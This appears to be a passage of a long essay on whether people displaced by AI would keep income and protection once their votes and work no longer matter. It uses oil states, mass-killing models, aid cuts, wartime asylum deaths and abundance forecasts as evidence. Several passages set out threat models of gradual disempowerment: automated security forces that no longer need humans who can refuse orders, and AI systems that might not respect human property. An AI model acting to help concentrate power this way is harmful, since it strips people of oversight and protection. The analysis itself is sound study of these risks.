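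A government can also remove people from the protected group by revoking their citizenship. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. The emir suspended the elected parliament that year, removing one place where citizens could have challenged the policy. Displaced people who depended on a citizens' income would therefore need protection for their citizenship as well as their payments.

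### Do most people in oil states live in abject poverty?

*Position*, the paper on token taxes, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for two of the three countries.

- **Oman:** By 2010 child deaths were far below the Middle East average of 32 per 1,000, which would be hard to achieve if most people were destitute. Some Omanis are poor and many young people struggle to find work, but most citizens have electricity, schooling and public health care.
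- **Saudi Arabia:** The government publishes little about poverty, so nobody outside it knows exactly how many citizens are poor. But average income is about $30,000 a year and fewer than 10 in every 1,000 children die before age five. Widespread free services and state employment make it implausible that most citizens are destitute. Poor migrants are a separate group, and the claim is about citizens.
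- **Venezuela:** The claim was close to the truth at the worst point of the country's recent collapse. A national survey by Venezuelan universities found about three quarters of people in extreme poverty by income in 2021, and about half a year later. Millions had already left.

Venezuela's oil output collapsed after years of mismanagement and underinvestment, and American sanctions later made matters worse. The government had less money to share as well as less reason to share it, so Venezuela is a poor example of a rich government that no longer needs its people. For people displaced by AI, the case mainly shows the danger of depending on a single source of revenue that politicians can ruin.

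### When resource income gives rulers a reason to kill

People without a political voice could face worse than neglect. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) examines when a group in power would gain materially by killing members of a rival group. Killing rivals leaves fewer people with a claim on the country's resource income, but the group in power also loses the value of the victims' work.

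A simplified version of their reasoning shows how these two effects compete. Suppose the ruling group has *a* members and its rivals have *b*, and that the law divides resource income *R* equally among everyone. If the rulers kill *k* rivals, and each rival's work was worth *v* a year to the ruling group, the rulers' yearly gain is

*R × [a / (a + b − k) − a / (a + b)] − k × v*

With 60 people in the ruling group and 40 rivals, the rulers start with 60% of the income. If they killed 20 rivals, their share would rise to 75%.

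| Resource income | Value of each rival's work to the rulers | Rulers' yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | Loss of $50,000 |
| $2 million | $10,000 | Gain of $100,000 |
| $1 million | $2,000 | Gain of $110,000 |

Killing becomes more profitable when resource income rises or when labour becomes less valuable. AI could bring both changes at once, by creating large incomes for its owners while making most people's work worth little.

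Esteban and colleagues also predict more mass killing where institutions limit how unequally rulers can divide the income. In the example above, rulers who could keep all the money would gain nothing by killing claimants. A rule that guarantees everyone a share is therefore dangerous if it doesn't also protect the recipients from being killed.

Comparisons of countries and of ethnic groups both supported the model's main predictions, including the link between mass killings and resources such as oil, gas and diamonds. The comparison of groups is useful because differences between countries, such as a weak economy, cannot by themselves explain why one group in a country is in more danger than another.

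But mass killings are rare, and most happen during or around civil wars, so it is hard to separate the effect of resources from the effects of the war itself. Calculated gain also only partly explains why people commit these crimes. Hatred, revenge and fear can lead people to kill even when it makes them poorer. Moral revulsion, disobedient soldiers and the threat of foreign intervention can also prevent killings that the perpetrators would have profited from.

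Displaced people would also come from every region and ethnicity and have relatives among the people still in work, which would make it harder to organise violence against them. The danger would be greater if AI displaced one ethnic group first, or if the owners of AI lived in another country. Even then, a ruler who wanted fewer claimants could expel people or take away their citizenship, as Gulf governments have done. Although the model is good evidence that worthless labour removes one restraint on violence, it does little to show that violence would follow.

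### How AI income differs from oil income

Companies cannot move an oilfield abroad when taxes rise, which is why the governments of oil states were able to take control of the industry in the 1970s. AI income is easier to move. *Position* notes that technology companies already transfer ownership of software and other intangible property to branches in low-tax countries, so they can report their profits there instead of where their customers are. A country could therefore lose wage tax revenue to automation without collecting much tax on AI income.

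Most governments might then resemble oil states before nationalisation, when foreign companies took much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy in that period, apparently because rulers did not yet control the money. But this is limited reassurance, because oil was a small part of most economies at the time and people still worked for a living. If foreign companies received most of the income from an automated economy, a government might want to support its displaced citizens but lack the money.

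The few countries that host the leading AI companies would be in a stronger position. AI depends on large data centres and advanced chips, and a handful of companies control most of them. A government would therefore need to collect tax in only a few places, much as an oil state collects royalties at the well. Whoever controls the government would have a large income that does not depend on popular consent, and the companies that pay it would have a great deal of influence.

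Data centres still need land, water, electricity and usually local permission. Holmes sees this as one of the last forms of leverage ordinary people have over the industry. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. But Holmes points out that a national government could overrule local planning decisions or take the land. Residents would then need a vote in national elections to protect their leverage.

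The largest difference from an AI economy is that oil rulers still need soldiers, police and officials to stay in power. Even Obiang has to keep his security forces loyal, and Gulf rulers employ huge numbers of citizens in government offices. These people and their families expect a share of the oil money. If AI and robots could do the work of security forces and officials, a ruler would have fewer people to satisfy than any oil monarch has had. The better-run oil states are good evidence that people can live well without being economically necessary, but their rulers all still needed some of their citizens.

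## People with neither votes nor needed labour

Rulers of oil states still need soldiers and officials. But governments that send foreign aid need almost nothing from most recipients, and during the world wars European governments needed nothing from most patients in psychiatric hospitals. Young children cannot vote or strike either. The treatment of these groups gives some idea of how much people provide out of goodwill.

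### Generosity in experiments

Altruists like those in Besley and Burgess's model, who help whether or not it wins votes, clearly exist. Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and can give any part of it to a stranger who cannot respond. The economist Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred of these experiments in 2011. Players gave away 28% on average, but more than a third gave nothing.

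People give less when they feel they have earned the money. In a 2002 experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues, most players who had earned their money by answering test questions kept all of it. The owners of AI companies will probably feel that they have earned their wealth too. But Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found in 1996 that players gave about three times as much to the Red Cross as to an anonymous student, so people give more when they think the money will meet a real need.

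These experiments involve small sums and a single decision, so public budgets are a better guide to whether displaced people would get lasting support.

### Pensioners and children in the United States

Pensioners and children both live mainly on other people's work, but only pensioners can vote. *Children and the Elderly* (Preston, 1984) reports that child poverty in the United States rose while poverty among older people fell sharply. This happened even though the number of older Americans grew by more than half between 1960 and the early 1980s and the number of children fell slightly. Other things being equal, those changes should have left more money for each child and less for each pensioner.

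| Official poverty rate | Children | People aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15.6% (under 14) | 24.6% |
| 1982 | About 23% (under 14) | 14.6% |
| 2024 | 14.3% (under 18) | 9.9% |

The 2024 figures in the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Who Experiences Poverty?* still show more poverty among children than among older people on the official measure, which counts only cash income. The supplemental measure also counts food aid and tax credits, and subtracts medical bills, which are higher for older people. On that measure, the first published figures for 2024 put poverty at about 15% among older people and 13% among children. Officials have since corrected errors in the thresholds, which changed the exact rates, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States*. Poverty rates alone therefore no longer show that pensioners do better than children.

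Smetters (2026) calculates in *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age* that the federal government spent $43,700 on each person aged 65 or over in the 2025 fiscal year and $4,300 on each person under 26. The gap was about as wide in 1984, when Preston put federal spending per child at 9% of spending per older person.

These figures leave out most of the cost of schools, which state and local governments pay. American public schools spend more than $16,000 a year per pupil. Adding that to the federal figure suggests that a schoolchild receives roughly half as much public money as a pensioner, rather than a tenth. Much of the money spent on pensioners pays for medical care, which costs far more for old people than for children.

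### Do votes explain the gap?

Pensioners have a claim that children lack, because they paid payroll taxes while they worked, but this explains only part of the gap. Smetters points out that general taxes pay for almost 45% of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and that many retirees have received more from these programmes than they paid in.

Pensioners also have allies among younger voters. Suppose a pension is worth $90,000 and costs $120,000 in payroll taxes over a working life. A 25-year-old would be better off without it. A 50-year-old who has already paid $80,000 would vote to keep it, because they have only $40,000 left to pay for a $90,000 pension. In Smetters's model, middle-aged and retired voters form a majority that keeps pensions going. Children have no such allies, since no adult will be a child again. Preston thought that if people lived their lives backwards,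 adults would insist on much better conditions for children.

Children have parents who vote, but parents have less electoral weight than one might expect. In the 1982 congressional elections, people living with a child cast only 38% of the votes. Turnout was 38% among family householders whose children were all under six and 60.5% among those with no children at home. Grandparents did not make up the difference. In a 1983 poll, people aged 50 and over opposed higher taxes for local schools by 62% to 28%, while younger people were evenly divided.

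Generous benefits may also have made pensioners more likely to vote. In 1966, a year after Congress created Medicare, Americans over 65 voted at lower rates than any age group between 35 and 64. By 1982, people aged 65 to 74 had the highest turnout of any age group. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has argued that Social Security, the public pension, gave older people both the means to take part in politics and a benefit to defend. If she is right, their votes are a better explanation of why the benefits have lasted than of why they began.

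The difference in political protection is easiest to see when governments cut spending. In 1981 and 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed large cuts to Social Security, and Congress rejected them. Over roughly the same period, Congress approved cuts to cash welfare for families. The number of children on this programme for every 100 in poverty fell from 72 in 1979 to 52 in 1982.

Something similar happened after the pandemic. In 2021 Congress temporarily expanded the child tax credit and paid it in full even to parents who earned nothing. With other emergency relief, this cut child poverty on the supplemental measure to a record low of 5.1%, according to *Analyzing the Census Bureau’s 2025 Poverty, Income, and Health Insurance Data*, a series of posts from CBPP, a think tank that campaigns for such programmes. Most of the relief ended in 2022, and child poverty then had its largest one-year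 rise in more than 50 years. By 2025 the rate was nearly three times its 2021 low, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *New Child Poverty Data Reinforce the Powerful Impact of Economic Policies* (2021, updated September 2026).

The current credit again gives less to the poorest families, and 19 million children do not get the full amount because their parents earn too little. Under these rules, parents who lost all their wages to AI would also lose the refundable credit.

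Votes therefore seem to explain part of the gap, mainly by making pensioners' benefits hard to cut. But most children will grow up to work, which gives them an advantage that displaced adults would lack. Preston quotes a 1642 Massachusetts school law that justified education as "profitable to the commonwealth".

### Non-citizens in Sweden

In 1976, Sweden gave foreign residents who had lived there for three years the right to vote in municipal and county elections, but not in national parliamentary elections. About 60% of them voted that year.

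Sweden's parliament changed the law for every municipality at once, so no municipality could choose to extend the vote just as it raised spending. If votes affect spending, it should have grown faster after the change where non-citizens made up more of the new electorate.

Vernby (2013), in *Inclusion and Public Policy*, found that Swedish municipalities with a sizeable share of non-citizen voters increased spending on education and on social and family services by up to 6%. Some of the money went to adult education and job training, which non-citizens used much more than Swedes did.

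Before immigrants in Sweden could vote, their children already went to the same schools as Swedish children, and most benefits depended on living in the country, not on citizenship. The vote improved services that non-citizens already received. This is encouraging for displaced people because it suggests that a welfare state built for its own voters may also cover residents who have no vote.

However, many of the non-citizens were Finns and Yugoslavs who had come to work in Swedish factories. Employers needed them, and they could have gone home. The reform therefore shows what a vote adds for workers who are needed, as the Voting Rights Act did in the American South. It does not show whether Sweden would have been as generous to people whose work nobody wanted.

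### What rich countries give to people abroad

Foreign aid is a closer test of goodwill because its recipients cannot vote in the countries that send it, and donors rarely depend on their work. The main donor countries gave 0.26% of their national income in 2025, down from 0.34% in 2024, according to the OECD (2026). Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

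Even this figure overstates what poor people abroad receive. About 13% of the aid paid for hosting refugees inside donor countries. Governments also use aid to win allies and contracts, so some of the rest is not given out of goodwill. But the figure leaves out private charity.

Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the drop, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Germany, France, Britain and Japan also made cuts. Humanitarian aid, which pays for food and shelter in emergencies, fell by 35.8%. The OECD expects total aid to fall by another 5.8% in 2026.

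Donors made these cuts mainly for political reasons, although many governments also had large debts. Donor countries' economies were still growing, by 1.7% in 2025, and aid had risen by a third between 2019 and 2023, a period that included the pandemic recession.

Donors did not divide the money according to need either. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from European Union institutions, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion. That is well over $1,000 per person in Ukraine and less than $25 per person in sub-Saharan Africa. Many Europeans feel close to Ukrainians, but they also want Ukraine to hold off Russia, so shared identity cannot explain the whole difference. Nearly half of Ukraine's money came through a special loan scheme, which makes the comparison less exact.

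Many voters also misjudge how much their governments give. In a poll by the health research group KFF in early 2025, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took 26% of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1%. The share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% after they were told the true figure. Goodwill may therefore depend on accurate information, as famine relief depends on a free press.

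### How many people have the aid cuts killed?

The largest estimates of deaths from aid cuts are projections. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet*, compared death rates in 133 countries with the amount of American aid each had received since 2001. Countries that received a lot had an estimated 15% or so fewer deaths than they otherwise would have. If the American cuts lasted, the study projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. Later work from the Barcelona Institute for Global Health, which covered cuts by all the main donors, projected 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts were mild and 22.6 million if they were severe.

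These totals could be too high. Countries that received more aid may have differed in other ways that also reduced deaths. Governments and charities may also replace part of the lost money, for example by buying HIV drugs themselves.

Other researchers have tried to estimate deaths that have already happened. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, multiplied the fall in American spending by estimates of how many lives each dollar had been saving, and arrived at between 500,000 and 1 million deaths in 2025. Their method avoids guessing about future budgets, but it still doesn't count actual deaths.

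Nobody has measured the total number of deaths. Many of the poorest countries do not register most deaths, and the American cuts also ended funding for the household surveys that researchers use to estimate them. The few deaths that have been recorded come from particular places. In April 2025, the charity Save the Children reported that eight people with cholera in South Sudan, five of them children, had died while walking to a distant clinic after the cuts closed services nearer home.

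A death toll in the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025 seems likely, because the cuts stopped treatments known to save lives. The totals for 2030 are much less certain, because they depend on what governments do next.

Aid recipients did better when someone with political influence took up their cause. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid but dropped a planned $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, after Republican senators objected. Christian groups whose members vote had long supported PEPFAR.

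### Hunger in psychiatric hospitals

Psychiatric patients in wartime Europe were citizens of the countries that failed them, so foreign nationality cannot explain their treatment. Most could not leave their hospitals, and few did work the war effort needed.

In France, about 76,000 psychiatric patients died in hospital between 1940 and 1944, roughly two and a half times the number expected at pre-war death rates. Hunger, cold and the diseases that follow them caused most of the 45,000 extra deaths. Official rations during the German occupation were too small to live on. Other French people got extra food from gardens, relatives on farms or the black market, but patients locked in hospitals mostly could not.

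Historians disagree about how far the French government was to blame. Max Lafont's 1987 book called the deaths a "gentle extermination", suggesting that the Vichy regime had let patients die on purpose. Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, who later studied the archives in more detail, found no order or plan to starve them. She blames scarcity, isolation and the low priority that officials gave to patients. In December 1942, after doctors protested, the government granted psychiatric hospitals extra food, and deaths then fell. The decision to grant extra food fits her explanation better than a policy of extermination, but it also shows that officials could have acted sooner.

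Patients had also died in large numbers in the First World War. The yearly death rate in English and Welsh asylums rose from about 10% before the war to about 20% in 1918. The psychiatrist John Crammer linked the rise to poorer diets and to the spread of tuberculosis in asylums that became overcrowded after the army took over others. Influenza added to the deaths in 1918. Most British civilians had enough to eat throughout the war, so a nationwide famine does not explain the deaths. In Germany, where food was much scarcer, the historian Heinz Faulstich estimated that about 70,000 more patients died than would have in peacetime.

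Germany's government went much further in the Second World War and murdered patients. It gassed about 70,000 in 1940 and 1941, and officials used a patient's ability to work as one of the main criteria for choosing victims. They calculated that the killings would save 885 million marks over ten years. In November 1942 Bavaria's interior ministry ordered hospitals to give better food to patients who did useful work. Doctors at some hospitals gave the others a diet with almost no fat or protein, which killed them within months.

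Relatives could sometimes interfere. Families wrote to hospitals and spread word of suspicious deaths, and in August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the murders from the pulpit. Hitler stopped the gassings that month, although historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, because the programme had already reached its target. The killing continued less visibly through starvation and drugs. In all, about 200,000 patients died in the German programme.

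The Nazi killing of disabled people is the most disturbing precedent for people displaced by AI, because officials explicitly sorted people by the value of their work. But the Nazis also believed that disabled people were a biological threat to the nation, and a government could stop needing people's work without believing anything like that.

### What protected people, and what failed them

Legal entitlement did the most to protect people, partly because permanent benefits continue by default. Social Security continues unless Congress votes to cut it. The expanded child credit ended because Congress did not vote to renew it, and governments set most aid budgets again every year or so. A permanent benefit can therefore survive in a parliament with too little goodwill to renew a temporary one. But the law protects people only if the government obeys it, and in Germany the government murdered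 patients even though killing them remained illegal throughout.

Relatives and allies with votes gave weaker protection. They could help only if they knew what was happening, cared about it and outnumbered the people who wanted the money for something else. Parents met the first two conditions but were a minority of voters. Many families of asylum patients had lost touch with them. Displaced people would have many working relatives at first, but fewer as AI took over more jobs.

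Shared identity helped less reliably. It may have brought Ukrainians more aid, but it did not protect French or British patients from hunger. Preston suspected that it also affected spending on American children, because they were more likely than the elderly to come from ethnic minorities, and voters could think of them as "other people's children". People displaced by AI would share a nationality with those still in work, but voters might come to see them as a separate and undeserving class.

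People without leverage have lost support even when it took few resources to provide. France had about 110,000 psychiatric patients in a population of 40 million, so feeding them properly would have taken less than 0.3% of the country's food. Donors also cut aid that was already a tiny share of their income. Scarcity made neglect worse, since the same French hospitals had kept far more patients alive before the war. But the British asylum deaths and the aid cuts of 2025 show that such people can lose support even when there is no general shortage.

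These groups either were small or lived in societies that still needed most people's work. Taxes on workers paid for the pensions, schools and aid, and most voters could be sure they would never be locked in an asylum or depend on foreign aid. A displaced majority would be harder to ignore but would also need far more money. If half the people in a country with an average income of $60,000 depended on the goodwill of the other half, and received only the 0.26% of national income that donors now give in aid, each displaced person would get about $310 a year.

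## Whether great wealth would make provision cheap enough

If AI made that country a thousand times richer, the same rate of giving, 0.26% of national income, would provide each displaced person with about $310,000 a year. The main objection to the pessimistic argument is that people with no voice or leverage might still live well in such a world, because supporting them would cost the powerful almost nothing.

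### Who expects abundance

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, notes in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that governments already redistribute a noticeable share of what their economies produce. If output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and that share stayed the same, he argues, people would on average be hundreds of times richer.

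Shulman also expects redistribution to become easier. High taxes now discourage work and investment, but once natural resources limit growth, governments could auction the right to use them with little harm to the economy. In his example, voters would easily choose receiving $100 million each from resource revenue over earning $500,000 a year in wages. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that sharing 1% of world output might let everyone live in luxury.

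Shulman limits this forecast to people who have some political influence, or whose rulers are willing to spend a modest part of the wealth on them. He thinks people could face poverty, torture and murder in dictatorships that no longer need them as soldiers, police or taxpayers.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) rely more on history. Developed countries spent less than 10% of output on social programmes in the early 20th century and now spend 15 to 35%. They expect AI to continue this trend, and calculate that a tenfold rise in American output and tax revenue could fund payments of over $150,000 a year to every adult. They take Qatar as an example to follow, where migrants do most of the work and citizens can retire at 50 on at least $5,700 a month. The three founded Mechanize, which builds tools to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

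They accept that people with no capital might starve, but think the risk is small in rich democracies. Their main evidence is that progressive taxes and welfare exist even though rich people would prefer to abolish them. This shows that the rich can lose to voters who work and pay taxes, but they might still win against voters whose work nobody needs.

The economist Robin Hanson relies on ownership instead of taxes to support displaced people. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he imagines an economy that doubles about every month, with investments growing roughly as fast, so $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But people without investments would miss these gains, and Hanson warns that those without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

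Human owners would also need the machines to respect their property. In one of Hanson's scenarios, the machines are copies of human minds, and he hopes they would leave people's savings alone, just as workers rarely kill pensioners for their money. One reason workers don't is that they expect to retire one day, as the copied minds would. Other kinds of AI might not have that reason.

### What it would cost

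World output will be about $128 trillion in 2026, according to the forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Giving $10,000 a year to each of the 8.2 billion people in a UN estimate for 2025 would cost $82 trillion. The table shows what share of output this would take, using

*share = number of people × payment per person / world output*

| World output compared with 2026 | Share needed for $10,000 each | Share needed for $1,000 each |
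|---|---|---|
| Same | 64% | 6.4% |
| 10 times | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| 100 times | 0.64% | 0.064% |
| 1,000 times | 0.064% | 0.0064% |

Donor countries now give 0.26% of their output in aid. If the powerful gave the same share of world output, that output would have to grow about 246-fold to provide $10,000 per person, or about 25-fold to provide $1,000. At the 2.6% growth that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects for this year, it would take about 214 years to reach $10,000 and about 125 to reach $1,000. If AI doubled output every year, it would take eight years to reach $10,000 and less than five to reach $1,000.

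Neither payment is generous at American prices. A single American living on $10,000 a year would be officially poor, and $1,000 a year is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. But money buys more in poorer countries. The IMF's estimate of world output, adjusted for this, is about $223 trillion. On that measure, output would need to grow only 142-fold to give everyone what $10,000 buys in America.

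AI could also make some services much cheaper. Wiblin points out that if software could do an expert's work on the 20 watts a human brain uses, the electricity would cost less than a cent an hour. A small income might then buy better teaching and medical advice than most people get today.

How soon great wealth could make provision cheap depends on how fast that wealth grows. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, accepts that AI could end material poverty. It estimates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 from 1% of it. This would take four years if their wealth doubled every three months, but more than 400 years if it grew by 2.6% a year.

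People could lose their jobs long before output had grown this much. If AI had only doubled world output by then, giving each person $10,000 would take 32% of it, near the top of the range that rich countries now spend on social programmes. Even after tenfold growth, these payments would take about 25 times the share that donors give.

The payments in *Life after work*, $150,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults, would cost even more. They would total $40 trillion a year, or 12% of American output after tenfold growth. A government could raise that in taxes, but it would need more than slight goodwill to do so. The abundance argument is therefore weakest in the early years of automation, when people may already have lost their leverage but the economy is not yet rich enough to support them cheaply.

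### Land and energy

These calculations assume that $10,000 will buy roughly what it buys now. The talk *The economics of transformative AI* calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer because even cheap resources have prices. Machines could make manufactured goods almost free, but their use of land and energy could drive up the price of both, which people also need.

Suppose an acre produces $1,000 of food a year, and a company offers $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The farmer would accept unless food prices rose about twentyfold. At that price, someone who used to spend $2,000 a year on food would need $40,000, so an income of $10,000 would not keep them alive. Better crops or factory-made food could reduce this effect by producing more from each acre.

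There is little sign of such a shortage yet. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5%. They also note that pasture in Montana costs only about $920 an acre. They think the owners' share could stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100% if machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

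Energy also limits how small people's share can become. Shulman estimates that Earth could sustain about a million watts per person. The average American uses roughly 10,000 watts, counting fuel as well as electricity, so giving everyone that much would take 1% of the total. That is about four times the share that donors give in aid, which is 0.26%. Giving people 0.26% of the energy would provide 2,600 watts each, close to today's world average.

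To collect a million watts per person, solar panels would also have to cover an area equal to three quarters of the world's land. That assumes they turn 40% of sunlight into electricity, about twice as much as most panels do now. Some could float at sea, but machines and farms would probably still compete for land.

Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat. If machines released more than the planet could radiate into space, Earth would become too hot for people, however much money they had. To prevent this, those in control would have to limit industry on Earth, which could cost them far more than paying everyone an income.

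Shulman expects industry to move into space, where about two billion times as much energy is available as on Earth. Leaving Earth to people would then mean giving up only a tiny share of the available energy. So Kulveit and colleagues' premise that human flourishing uses a substantial share of resources is most plausible while machines still depend on Earth.

### Rivalry between states

Governments that want to support their people may fear falling behind those that don't. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that this competition could eventually push spending on people towards zero. About 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, so most of the competing governments may have little reason to protect that spending.

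How far a state falls behind its rivals by providing for its people depends on whether it gives them a fixed sum or a fixed share of output. Imagine two states with equal output, which doubles every year if they reinvest all of it. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fixed sum on its people each year, equal to 10% of its first-year output. That sum soon becomes tiny compared with output, so the second state's output ends up about 10% lower than its rival's, which puts it about eight weeks behind. If it spent 10% of its output every year instead, its output would be 40% lower after ten years and 64% lower after 20.

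Most states could probably survive an eight-week delay, so rivalry need not rule out a modest guaranteed income, though it is more of a threat to people's hopes of sharing in growth. The delay would be longer if provision began while the economy was still small. Giving everyone $10,000 would take 64% of the world's output today. A state that spent that share on supporting people in the first year would end up about 18 months behind, which a government that feared losing a war might not accept.

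Investors could also move their money to countries that tax them less. Trammell and Patel describe two countries that start with equal amounts of capital, where investors put all their new money into the one with lower taxes. If investments earn 5% a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about ten years, and if they earn 100%, after about one year. Fast growth would therefore make provision cheaper, but without an international agreement it would also make the taxes that pay for it harder to keep.

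### Average wealth and actual incomes

If American output grew tenfold, the average would be about $950,000 a year for every man, woman and child. Most people might receive almost none of it. Trammell and Patel report who owned the shares held by American households in 2023:

| Group of households, by wealth | Share of household stock owned |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
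| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If all income went to shareholders in these proportions, the poorest half would receive an average of about $19,000 each after tenfold growth. This average is misleading, because 42% of Americans own no shares and would get nothing. Many poorer families own homes, but Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would become much more valuable in an automated economy. They expect ownership to become more concentrated, since rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns.

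The gap between countries could be harder to close. The United States and China already produce more than 42% of the world's output. Poorer countries have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop if machines can run without workers. A poor country without much capital might then have little to tax, and its people would depend on the goodwill of foreigners.

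### Being able to pay and choosing to pay

The decline of working horses shows that a society may not keep what it can afford to keep. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and growing their feed took about a quarter of its cropland. By 1960, tractors and trucks had replaced most of them, and about 3 million were left. The American economy had grown roughly fourfold over the same period, so the country could have kept its horses more easily than before. Instead, farmers bred fewer, sent many to slaughter and used the land for other crops.

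The number of horses later recovered to nearly 7 million, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them and are wealthier than before. That is about a quarter as many horses as people once kept for work.

People have protections that horses never had. Horses could not own property, vote or organise, and their owners could legally stop them breeding or have them killed. What happened to horses is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to people, but it shows that growing wealth doesn't by itself protect those whose work has lost its value.

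Unlike horses, people could also threaten the powerful. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because new technology, such as engineered viruses, could let small groups do great damage. In a comment on their essay, a researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper replies that this would make a large, free population a liability that states would want to reduce. If so, states would still have their main reason to treat people badly even if food and housing were cheap.

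The evidence on whether goodwill grows with wealth is mixed. Social spending has taken a rising share of output as countries have grown richer, but most of those countries had voters whose work was needed. Donor countries cut aid sharply in 2025 while their economies were growing. Growth raises the value of whatever share the powerful choose to give, but it would not help displaced people if the powerful gave them nothing.

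People are less likely to get nothing if many owners control the wealth. More than a third of players in dictator games give nothing. Suppose each owner had a one-in-three chance of doing the same. If one ruler controlled everything, the chance of people getting nothing would be one in three. If ten owners each held a tenth of the world's wealth and decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse would be less than one in 50,000. If world output were a thousand times larger than today, any one of the ten could give everyone $10,000 a year with 0.64% of their income.

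Real owners would not make such independent choices. They might share beliefs or compete too fiercely to give anything away, and people who seize power may be less generous than the average player. Their money would also have to reach the people who need it. North Korea's government diverted much of the foreign food aid sent during its famine, so even a generous owner might be unable to help people living under a hostile ruler.

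## Arrangements that could protect people without leverage

Displaced people would be safer if their income did not depend on an owner's generosity, because a generous owner can die, lose power or change their mind. Governments and AI companies could set up several kinds of protection while people still have leverage. Each should be judged by whether it would last once powerful people wanted to end it.

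### Elections and money

People with an effective vote could use it to defend every other protection. To keep votes effective, Bell and Korinek recommend secure and accessible elections, public money for campaigns, and rules against officials going to work for the companies they used to regulate. They would also let citizens decide part of the public budget directly.

Seattle lets people with no money to spare fund political candidates. Since 2017 the city has given eligible residents four $25 vouchers each to donate to local candidates, and a property tax covers the cost. Ten thousand residents could provide $1 million, so a candidate could risk offending rich donors. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that governments cannot limit what companies spend on their own political advertising, so an AI company could still outspend the voucher holders.

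*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post sympathetic to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. Donors have less influence over these members because they never run for office. However, most assemblies can only advise. In 2019, French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened many others.

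### Police and soldiers who can refuse

Voting rights give people little protection if a government can safely ignore an election. Ignoring one is riskier when the government relies on human police and soldiers, who may refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government in Leipzig. The security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In China that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

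Refusal works better when an order needs many people to carry it out. If an unlawful order needs 20 commanders and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 12%. If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to two, that chance rises to 81%. Real commanders influence one another, so 12% is probably too low, but having fewer commanders still means fewer chances for someone to refuse.

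A law could require human officers to carry out arrests and approve any use of force against civilians, and human judges to decide cases. Taxpayers would pay more for slower policing. Generals would resist such a rule in wartime, when a slower army might lose, but the rule would be easier to justify for domestic police. A government with enough automated police could repeal the law and enforce the change without anyone's cooperation.

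### Alaska's dividend

Another approach is to give people a share of the wealth itself. In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The legislature first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck that plan down, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, and the state has paid equal dividends to all eligible residents since 1982.

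The first dividend was $1,000. After that, a formula in state law set the payment at about half of the fund's average yearly income over five years. The dividend fell to $331 in 1984, rose to $1,964 in 2000 and then fluctuated with the markets, reaching $2,072 in 2015.

Alaska's oil revenue had collapsed by 2016, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's Permanent Fund dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled that the state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, and that this rule applied to the fund's income. Legislators therefore had to approve the dividend every year like other spending, and the governor could veto it.

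The table shows payments per person since then, mostly from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Dividend | Extra energy payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | None | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | None | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | None | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | None | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 | None | $992 |
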